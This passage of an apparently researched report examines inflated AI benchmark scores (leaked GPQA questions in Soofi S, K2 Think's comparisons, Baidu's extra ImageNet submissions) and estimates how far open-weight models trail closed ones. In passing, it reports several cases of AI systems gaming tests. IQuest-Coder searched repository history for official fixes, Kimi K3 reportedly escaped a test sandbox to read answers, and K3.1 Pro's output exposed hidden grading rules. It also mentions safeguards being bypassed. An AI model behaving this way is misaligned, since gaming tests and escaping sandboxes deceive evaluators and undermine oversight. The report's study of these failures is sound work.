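| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |

The model improved just as much on MuSR questions it had not trained on, so it had learned something about that kind of question instead of memorising answers. A re-test with new MuSR questions would confirm the higher score. Training on exact copies of MBPP tasks helped mainly with those same tasks. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles did not reliably raise the score, and one method of rewording lowered it by more than eight points.

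A related test can show how far such an improvement extends. The MuSR training did not help on True Detective, a set of mystery puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored only 28% there before training, close to the 24% expected from guessing. The model may have been too weak for a modest improvement to show. Training on reworded MBPP tasks raised the score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have improved at programming more generally.

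Those experiments used far more test-like material than a model would normally encounter. To test a more realistic amount, the researchers estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples match any given test item. They then trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B each scored 11.4 points higher on the other 125 questions than when trained on clean data, and Qwen3-8B scored 9.9 points higher.

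Copies of MuSR questions made up 5% of the training examples. That share is realistic for simple programming exercises but probably not for MuSR, because the search found no MuSR-like problems in Olmo's data. For Olmo 3, training on the copies made no difference to performance on the other questions after five passes. More than half of the final gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

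## Disputed scores from 2015 to 2026

Outside laboratory experiments, at least one national AI project has trained its model on reworded test questions. In July 2026 a state-funded German consortium withdrew its results on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, after outsiders found reworded GPQA questions in training data it had published. Four other disputes since 2015 involved different faults, including flattering comparisons, errors in test software and breaches of submission limits. The clearest case of deliberate rule-breaking probably had little effect on the score.

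### Soofi S

Soofi is short for Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models. The German AI Association leads the consortium, which brings together research institutes, universities and two start-ups. Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi* puts the federal funding at about €20 million, with EU co-financing. The consortium trained its first model, Soofi S, on Deutsche Telekom's computers in Munich between March and May 2026.

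The project aims to make German companies and public bodies less dependent on foreign AI, so comparisons with other countries' models matter. Fraunhofer IIS's launch note, *Soofi S 30B-A3B* (2026), states that the model "outperforms all previous European sovereign language models". The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported on 13 July that Soofi S had the highest average scores in German and English among fully open models. In September, *AI made in Germany* (2026), an article on a website that presents Germany to readers abroad, introduced the model by naming China and the United States as the front runners so far.

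*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) explains how GPQA's test questions got into the model's training data. The team built a dataset called QA-base from 25 standard benchmarks so that the model could practise on test-like questions. It was supposed to contain only reworded questions from each benchmark's training split, the part published for practice. GPQA has no training split, but on Hugging Face its entire test set carries the site's default label, "train". The program that built QA-base selected questions by label, so it included the test set in English and in machine-translated German.

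Outside users noticed the fault by reading QA-base soon after the launch. The consortium confirmed it, checked the rest of the dataset and found the same mistake with three other benchmarks (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks). It had not reported scores on any of those. By 24 July it had published a revised technical report without the GPQA results.

QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for the second phase of training, but the consortium repeated it ten times. During that phase, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a widely reported subset of 198 questions, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The team was monitoring the scores and saw nothing odd, because there was no sudden jump and other tests improved too. HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science part of MMLU by 9.0. Droste and colleagues say nobody could have distinguished this slow inflation from real progress from the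 curve alone.

### GPQA's share of the lead over Nvidia

Soofi S has the same architecture as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, so a comparison between them mainly reflects how each developer trained its model. One claim is that GPQA supplied about 70% of Soofi S's lead over Nemotron. The published figures support this on one measure, the consortium's Capability Index, which divides each model's result in five areas by the best result among the plotted models and averages the five.

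The table applies that method to the revised averages. Nemotron's GPQA-Diamond score is calculated from the 9.6-point gap that The Decoder reported at launch. The best GPQA-Diamond score is an assumption. The code score is the average of the HumanEval and MBPP scores.

| Area | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Best model | Lead, as a percentage of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.0 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 3.0 |
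| GSM8K | 86.1 | 86.5 | 86.5 | −0.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.4 | 33.8 | 50 (assumed) | 19.2 |
| English average | 77.3 | 76.7 | 81.3 | 0.7 |
| German average | 85.3 | 80.7 | 87.6 | 5.3 |

The five leads total 27.7, and GPQA-Diamond accounts for 69% of that. The share would be 72% if Soofi S had the best GPQA-Diamond score, and 67% if the best score were 55. The claim is therefore about right for the index, but it does not apply to every comparison between Soofi S and Nemotron. Without GPQA, Soofi S still leads by 4.6 points on the German average and 0.6 on the English average. On GLP-DE, a test of German proficiency, it leads by 15.1.

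The 70% also includes the whole GPQA lead, even any part that Soofi S would have had without the leak. That part was probably small, because the 9.6-point lead on GPQA-Diamond is out of line with the results on similar tests. Soofi S leads Nemotron by only 1.1 points on MMLU's science questions and 1.2 on ARC-Challenge, another science test, and trails by 0.2 on MMLU-Pro. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, since the GPQA-Diamond lead is about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference if the two models' results correlate at 0.5.

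The consortium could measure the effect by repeating the second phase of training without the leaked questions. That phase used about a quarter of the training tokens, so repeating it in full would take roughly 62,000 processor-hours, compared with 253,000 for the original training.

### What the correction left open

The consortium removed GPQA and a group of held-out tests that had included it from every model's results. The averages for Soofi S then rose from 70.1 to 77.3 in English and from 79.1 to 85.3 in German, because the removed tests were harder than the rest. Its place among fully open models did not change. It leads Olmo 3 32B by 1.5 points in English and the Swiss model Apertus 70B by 5.9 in German.

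The revised scores come from the same model, whose training data included the GPQA questions. Any later GPQA result for Soofi S, or for a model built from it, would therefore be unreliable.

To prevent a repeat, the team now checks each dataset against an approved list of training splits, which deals directly with the cause. It also searches the final training data for word sequences from its tests. This search would probably have missed many of the GPQA questions because they were reworded, just as similar filters missed most such items in Olmo 3's training data.

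The rest of QA-base is benchmark-directed training, which the consortium disclosed and considers legitimate. Some of the remaining scores may therefore reflect practice with particular tests. The code results are a reason for caution. Soofi S beats Nemotron by 1.6 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MBPP, two old and widely copied tests, but trails it by 7.1 on LBPP, a newer test with fresh problems written to avoid leaks. LBPP has only 161 problems, so the 7.1-point gap is just under two standard errors.

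According to The Decoder, the start-up ellamind confirmed the results with test data that it had withheld. This is useful evidence, but ellamind belongs to the consortium, and two of its researchers helped build the original evaluation. A check by someone with no stake in the model would be more convincing.

Nothing suggests that the consortium meant to cheat. A team that wanted to hide leaked questions probably wouldn't have published the dataset that contained them. But the consortium was careless. GPQA requires users to agree not to post its questions online, to keep them out of training data. The consortium published reworded versions, so other developers could also train on them by mistake.

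Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the project's advisers, argues that the episode shows the value of openness. He has a point, although it was the open data that mattered. If the consortium had published only the weights, Soofi S might still have its GPQA score. The Fraunhofer launch note says the consortium released the weights, but Soofi's website describes tests with industry partners and says there has been no general release.

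### K2 Think

In the dispute over K2 Think, the developer's choice of comparisons mattered as much as leaked questions. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released the model in September 2025 with the Emirati technology group G42. K2 Think has 32 billion parameters and builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5. The university said the model matched or beat much larger ones at mathematics, which, if true, would support the United Arab Emirates' claim to be a leading AI power.

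The claim rested mainly on an average over four sets of competition problems. In the university's technical report, K2 Think scored 67.99, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 67.20 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 64.43. Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab published a rebuttal, "Debunking the Claims of K2-Think". They found that 87 of the 173 problems in one set, Omni-HARD, were also in K2 Think's public training data.

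The average gave every problem equal weight, and the other three sets had only 30 problems each. Omni-HARD therefore accounted for 66% of the weight, and the leaked problems alone accounted for 33%. The table lists Omni-HARD separately from the other sets.

| Model | Headline average | Omni-HARD | Average of the other three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think | 67.99 | 60.73 | 81.94 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 67.20 | 57.76 | 85.35 |
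| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64.43 | 53.22 | 85.97 |

K2 Think scores lower than both rivals on the other three sets combined. Its headline lead over gpt-oss-120B is about two problems out of 263. The leak could therefore have changed which model came first by helping with only a few of the 87 problems, but nobody has shown how many it helped with.

The Zurich researchers also objected that K2 Think used a second language model to plan each solution and choose the best of three answers, while the models it was compared with did not. By the university's own figures, this help raised K2 Think's average score by about four points. When the researchers ran K2 Think without it, the model did no better than other open models of similar or smaller size. The researchers also objected that the university had run the gpt-oss models at medium instead of high reasoning effort.

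The university disclosed the second model and the three attempts in its technical report. A company is entitled to advertise a whole system, but it then needs to compare that system with rivals given the same help. These choices all favoured K2 Think, either because the university wanted a striking result or because the team tuned its own system carefully and ran its rivals' models on default settings. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

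### Reflection 70B and IQuest-Coder

Two smaller developers published scores that their own test software had inflated. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the writing-software company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B and called it the world's best open-source model. It was a version of Meta's Llama, fine-tuned on synthetic data from the start-up Glaive, in which Shumer had invested a small amount. He claimed that it scored 99.2% on GSM8K and 79.7% on MATH.

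The GSM8K score attracted suspicion immediately. Hugh Zhang, whose team had written the GSM1k re-test, pointed out that more than 1% of GSM8K's reference answers were wrong, so a model that solved every problem correctly should score below 99%. Others who downloaded the weights could not reproduce the claims. Artificial Analysis found that the model scored the same as Llama 3 70B on MMLU and well below the newer Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer said the upload had gone wrong and gave testers access to a private service, where the model did better, but not as well as he had claimed.

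Shumer apologised five days after the launch. In October, Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published a post-mortem with code and new results. He blamed a bug in how the scoring program handled responses from an outside service. His corrected scores were 95.2% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH, with little change on MMLU and GPQA. Those results were still higher than most outsiders had measured. Some users also suspected that the private service was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Nobody can check this from the published weights, because the suspicion concerns what ran on the company's servers. The scoring bug explains part of the gap, but it is unclear whether the developers misled people about the rest.

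IQuest Lab, backed by the Chinese investment firm Ubiquant, released the open-weight coding model IQuest-Coder at the start of January 2026 and claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users who read the transcripts the lab published found that in about a quarter of the tasks, the model had searched the project's stored history, which contained later changes, including the official fix. The benchmark's maintainers had already closed this loophole, but the lab had used an older version of the test environment.

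The lab repeated the test with the updated version and lowered its claim by 5.2 points, to 76.2%. That is a difference of 26 tasks out of 500. The model had looked at the history in about 120 tasks, so it could evidently solve many of those without it. The drop may even overstate the loophole's effect, because scores on this benchmark can differ by several points between two runs of the same model.

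The lab published the transcripts, which suggests it had overlooked the loophole. Other developers' models had also used it. When researchers reported it to the maintainers in September 2025, their examples included Claude 4 Sonnet, a closed model, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-Coder.

### Baidu's 200 submissions

Of the five cases, Baidu's breach of the ImageNet rules in 2015 is the most clearly deliberate. That May, its researchers reported an error rate of 4.58% for their image classifier on the benchmark, compared with 4.82% for Google's and 4.94% for Microsoft's. Baidu had built a supercomputer for this work and was competing with both companies for staff and reputation.

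ImageNet's organisers kept the answers secret and allowed two submissions a week. On 2 June 2015 they announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit allowed about 48. The organisers found this in their server records, which also showed more than 40 submissions in five days in March. They said Baidu's results might not be comparable with other teams' and asked the team not to submit again for 12 months.

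The team apologised and added a note to its paper. Baidu later dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, and said he had told junior engineers to exceed the limit.

The extra submissions probably did not account for all of Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google. The test had 100,000 images, so the standard error of a score was only about 0.07 points. If the 200 submissions had been equally good models with unrelated errors, the best score would have been about 0.18 points too high on average. Versions of the same classifier make many of the same mistakes, which would make the excess smaller. Using earlier scores to design later versions could have increased the excess, but Kaggle competitions with large test sets suggest this effect is usually modest.

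Even a slightly inflated score matters when the lead is small, and Google's researchers had not had the same opportunity. The organisers were therefore right to treat the comparison as unfair, even though they did not know how much the score was inflated.

### The end of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Two influential benchmarks ended without misconduct by any single developer. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which opened in 2023, tested all models with the same software to make their scores comparable. Users soon noticed that Llama 65B's MMLU score was much lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face investigated in June 2023 by testing several models on three versions of MMLU.

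| Version of MMLU | Llama 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|
| The leaderboard's software | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| The benchmark authors' software | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| Stanford's HELM software | 63.7% | 57.1% |

The three versions of the MMLU test phrased the questions slightly differently and had different rules for deciding which answer a model had chosen. Falcon led Meta's Llama by 3.9 points with the leaderboard's software but trailed by 7.8 and 6.6 points with the other two versions. MMLU was one of four tests in the ranking at the time, so part of the lead that Falcon's Emirati developers were advertising came from a software choice that neither they nor Meta had made. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, later changed the software.

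A year later, Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its leaderboard. It said that the old ones had become too easy, that some contained errors and that some newer models showed signs of contamination. The new set included GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. In March 2025, Hugging Face retired the leaderboard after evaluating more than 13,000 models. It said that the tests were becoming obsolete and that the ranking could encourage developers to improve in directions that no longer mattered.

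### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection of tasks from the original SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had reviewed 138 tasks that its older model o3 could not solve consistently, and judged that 59.4% of them had faulty tests or descriptions. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes the two main types of faulty test. "Narrow" tests reject correct programs over an unstated detail, such as a function name, while "wide" tests check for behaviour not specified in the task.

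About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best models had already reached about 81%. A model could pass a narrow test by remembering the expected name from its training data, so further gains might have reflected memory more than skill. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original solutions or task descriptions for some tasks.

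OpenAI had a commercial interest in the decision, because entries using a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.5, then led the public leaderboard. But OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model, and faulty tests are a problem whichever model ranks first.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but it withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after finding that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. Ganhotra reports that the best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI did not publish a list of the faulty tasks after either audit, so outsiders could not recalculate the ranking on the sound ones. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

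### Error, deceit and the direction of mistakes

The table compares the five disputes over particular models.

| Case | Main stake | Main fault | How people found it | Effect on the result | Evidence about intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2015 | Rivalry with Google and Microsoft | At least 200 submissions from 30 accounts | Organisers' server records | Unknown, probably small | Baidu said a team leader ordered it |
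| Reflection 70B, 2024 | A start-up's publicity | Scoring bug, irreproducible claims | Tests of the public weights | MATH fell from 79.7% to 70.8% | Disputed |
| K2 Think, 2025 | National prestige | Leaked problems, unequal comparisons | Search of the training data, new tests | First place not secure | Unclear |
| IQuest-Coder, 2026 | A new laboratory's reputation | Official fixes available during the test | Published transcripts | Fell from 81.4% to 76.2% | Points to an oversight |
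| Soofi S, 2026 | National prestige | GPQA questions in training data | Published dataset | GPQA results withdrawn | Points to an oversight |

Even honest developers are more likely to publish mistakes that help them, because they look harder for the cause of a bad result than a good one. The fact that all five faults could raise the developer's score is therefore not necessarily evidence of dishonesty. Soofi S, for example, scored only 9.8% in its first run on Minerva-500, a set of mathematics problems. Droste and colleagues investigated and found that the test software was cutting off long answers. Fixing this raised Soofi S's score to 79.4% and Nemotron's from 5.6% to 64.0%. The team did not investigate the rise on GPQA because it looked like ordinary progress.

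Intent is easier to judge from a developer's conduct than from the score alone, because an innocent leak and a deliberate one can produce exactly the same score. Using thirty accounts when the limit is two submissions a week is hard to explain as an accident. Publishing the data or transcripts that reveal a fault suggests that the fault was not deliberate. Most developers publish neither, which makes their intent harder to judge.

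### What a fair count would need

National prestige was a major stake for Soofi S and K2 Think. Commercial rivalry or publicity mattered more in the cases of Baidu, Reflection 70B, IQuest-Coder and Meta, which entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena. The two groups are too small, and their faults too different, to show whether national prestige makes inflated scores more likely.

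These are also only the cases that someone caught. Outsiders found four of the five faults through openly released weights, data or transcripts, and they found the leak in ERNIE the same way. Suppose that developers release 100 open-weight and 100 closed models, and that ten scores in each group have a serious fault. If outsiders find 60% of the faults in the open models and 10% of those in the closed ones, the public will hear of six open cases and one closed case, and open models will look six times worse even though both groups have the same number of faulty scores.

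Developers of closed models sometimes acknowledge the problem. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI warned of evidence of memorisation alongside the SWE-Bench Pro score in its launch post for GPT-5.5, and that Anthropic said in its notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some tasks in three SWE-bench tests. Both companies also reported results on internal coding benchmarks that outsiders cannot examine. OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on one of these without saying how it had chosen or checked the tasks.

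A fair count would start with a random sample of open and closed model launches, chosen before anyone knew which scores were faulty. An auditor would then need the same evidence from every developer. For closed models, the auditor would need confidential access to search the training data for test questions, as outsiders could do with QA-base. The auditor would also need full transcripts of the test runs, like those that exposed IQuest-Coder's error, and records of every version and benchmark the developer tried, including unpublished results.

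## Results from hidden tests and outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have reproduced some developers' scores and still judged the models to be much further behind the leaders than the developers' tables suggested. In April 2026 CAISI confirmed DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, but estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. The benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report implied a gap of about two months.

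### DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI (2026) tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five areas and had committed to its overall suite beforehand, so it could not drop tests whose results it disliked. Two of the nine were hidden. CAISI wrote one of them, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles. The table compares V4 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that V4 roughly matched according to DeepSeek's own figures.

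| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | 92–95% | 96–97% | +1 to +5 |
| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security challenges) | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| PortBench (hidden) | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (hidden) | 63% | 46% | −17 |

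V4 did worst on the two hidden tests, as we would expect if its scores on public ones were inflated. But it did almost as badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI does not class as held-out. These three tests require long work with tools or unfamiliar reasoning, and V4 may be weaker at both. The mathematics scores are also too close to 100% to show much of a gap.

NIST's December 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking support the second explanation. The model trailed OpenAI's GPT-5 by only 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.1 on GPQA, but by 15.1 on CVE-Bench and 33.5 on Cybench, two public tests of security skills. A large gap on agent tasks can therefore appear even when the questions are public.

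CAISI combines its results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model i has one ability, θ(i), each task j has one difficulty, δ(j), and the chance of success is:

P(model i solves task j) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−(θ(i) − δ(j))) )

On the scale CAISI uses for publication, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of success. V4 scored 800 ± 28 and Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27, so on tasks that Opus solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 24% of the time. The ± figures are 95% intervals, which account for chance but not for the choice of tests. CAISI weights the five areas equally, which, across the nine tests in its results, puts half the total weight on the three tests where V4 did worst. A laboratory choosing a model for science questions would calculate a much shorter lag.

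CAISI's presentation was also less neutral than its method. One chart contrasts the benchmarks DeepSeek chose with CAISI's, but from CAISI's it shows only tests on which V4 lagged. The eight-month estimate, however, uses the whole suite.

### Kimi K3 on cyberattack tasks

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 a week after its release, before Moonshot had published the weights. NIST calls the results preliminary and says K3's hosting arrangements limited the evaluators to a few tests.

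ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. According to TechInformed, the score gives credit for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The table includes the more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* and compares K3 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

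| Measure | Leading US models, average | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Tasks on which the model gained full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

NIST shows 95% error bars on the ExploitBench scores. As a rough check, a score of 32.2% on 41 independent tasks has a standard error of at most about 7 points. The 44-point gap between K3 and the leaders is more than four times the largest possible standard error of the difference, so chance cannot explain it. K3's 7.8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain, though K3 also got further in the network attack. All 41 tasks concern one piece of software, so the result is a narrow measure of general security skill.

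K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable US models completed it six and seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it.

### Why K3 could still rank third on a general index

K3 had just come third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, but none of the current or retired tests listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* is devoted to cyberattacks. Even if ExploitBench had made up a tenth of the index, a deficit of 44 points on it would have set K3 back only 4.4 points against the leaders.

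Recent progress in closed models also made the gap look large. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has measured. A model that matched the best ones from just before those jumps would trail by many points but only a few months. AISI had found GLM-5.2 about level with closed models from November 2025 on network attacks and from February 2026 on shorter tasks. Since K3 outscored GLM-5.2, it was probably no more than five to eight months behind in July.

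The evaluators also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which would have blocked some of the requests. The comparison therefore shows the most those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain K3's uneven results. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, alleges that Moonshot trained K3 on output from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so that output would contain few examples of such help. The theory fits the scores, but they could also be explained if Moonshot had spent less effort on security. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own architecture.

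### A general index with mostly private questions

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index, in which tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the total. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights. The best models with published weights scored 32.

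Leaked questions might explain part of the change. K3.1 Pro came first on only one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and researchers found hidden grading rules in its output on that test. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest score of any open-weight model, 28%, so K3.1 Pro scored no higher. K3.1 Pro had beaten DeepSeek's model by eight points on the public DeepSWE tasks.

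However, the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond (31 points) and Terminal-Bench-Science (29), neither of which Artificial Analysis describes as private. It was 27 points on CritPt v2, a private physics test. The new version also replaced several kinds of task, so its results do not isolate the effect of keeping tests private.

Removing easy questions can by itself widen the gap between two models' scores. Artificial Analysis uses 40 of the 70 questions in CritPt v2, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40, and K3.1 Pro scored 45%. If both also solved the other 30, their scores on the full test would be 84% and 69%, a gap of 15 points instead of 27.

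Outside testing confirmed published results on at least one benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0. Artificial Analysis ran the tasks in its own harness and got scores within a point of Cognition's for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Evaluators' interests

CAISI belongs to a department whose leaders have presented CAISI's results as American victories. AISI is also a government body, but it has less obvious reason to favour American companies, so its tests of GLM-5.2 are a useful check on CAISI's. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI found the same on its shorter tasks.

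Commercial evaluators can have a more direct conflict of interest. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and designed the comparison. The result may still be right, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

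Z.ai, which has its own interests, reported at the launch of GLM-5.3 in August that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The model did less well on other security benchmarks. The private evaluator Irregular later tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leading models. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code. Irregular's scenarios test different skills from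 CyberGym, so the CyberGym score may be accurate, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 leads in security overall.

### Different harnesses and weaker elicitation

Two developers can publish very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the launch tables of four models from September 2026. On AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus leads in both tables, by 7.3 points in Anthropic's and 3.6 in Meta's. Differences in the benchmark's version, tools, time limits or scoring could explain the discrepancies.

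Launch tables also mix sources. Google and Meta took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard, and OpenAI's table repeats a block of figures from Anthropic's. Reusing a published score is reasonable if the settings match, but a developer can spend weeks tuning the harness for its own model and then compare the result with a rival's older score. Marie cites a case in which researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without changing the model.

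CAISI avoids this by running every model in the same agent software with the same token budget, though the software may suit some models better than others. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. But when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, and the number of tasks from 70 to 96, the open models still matched the same closed models.

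Extra effort can also make an open-weight model look stronger. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that all of K3's published scores use maximum effort, which typically takes many more tokens than Fable or Sol use in similar tests.

A closed service is harder to define than a downloadable model because it can include filters, hidden instructions and other software around the model. An open-weight model is only a set of files, but its score depends on how well the tester runs them. CAISI therefore reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result before relying on its own set-up, and SemiAnalysis ran older open models with the software and hardware in use when they came out. Mistakes in the test environment can also affect scores. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that a test environment with internet access let K3 read published answers.

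### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

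The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and would have been 53 days behind when it launched as a service on 24 October. By the same measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95, so the lag at release shows no steady narrowing across these four models.

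Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* defines the lag in a way that favours open models. It takes the best open-weight model on each day from January to May 2026 and finds the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better, so a lead too small to be statistically significant doesn't count. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on cyber tasks alone, using a separate Epoch index.

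Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimates the gap at 4.4 months. Mozilla based its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete. It campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called Mozilla's report partly advocacy.

| Estimate | Area | Open-weight model | Lag |
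|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
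| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different models and dates. They all compare public models, so the lag behind the leading companies' private models is longer.

### What inflated scores would do to the estimates

Inflation changes the lag only if it affects open and closed models differently. If b is the average excess in open models' scores minus the excess in closed models' scores, and v is the number of points the closed leaders gain per month, then:

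true lag ≈ measured lag + b / v

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put open models about 7 points, or three months, behind closed models on its general index, which implies that the leaders were gaining about 2.3 points a month. If open models' scores were inflated by two points more than closed models' scores, the true lag would be about 3.9 months. If the difference were five points, it would be about 5.1 months. The true lag would be shorter if closed models' scores were the more inflated, which is possible because closed models have also recalled parts of SWE-bench Verified.

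Raschka's measure can change more abruptly because it depends on the release dates of a few closed models. If K3.1 Pro deserved 323 points, like Ergo, instead of 337, its lag on 3 December would be 177 days instead of 93. An excess of 14 points, about 4% of its score, would have cut its measured lag almost in half. A smaller excess might make no difference, depending on where Fable 5, the previous leading closed model, scored between 323 and 337.

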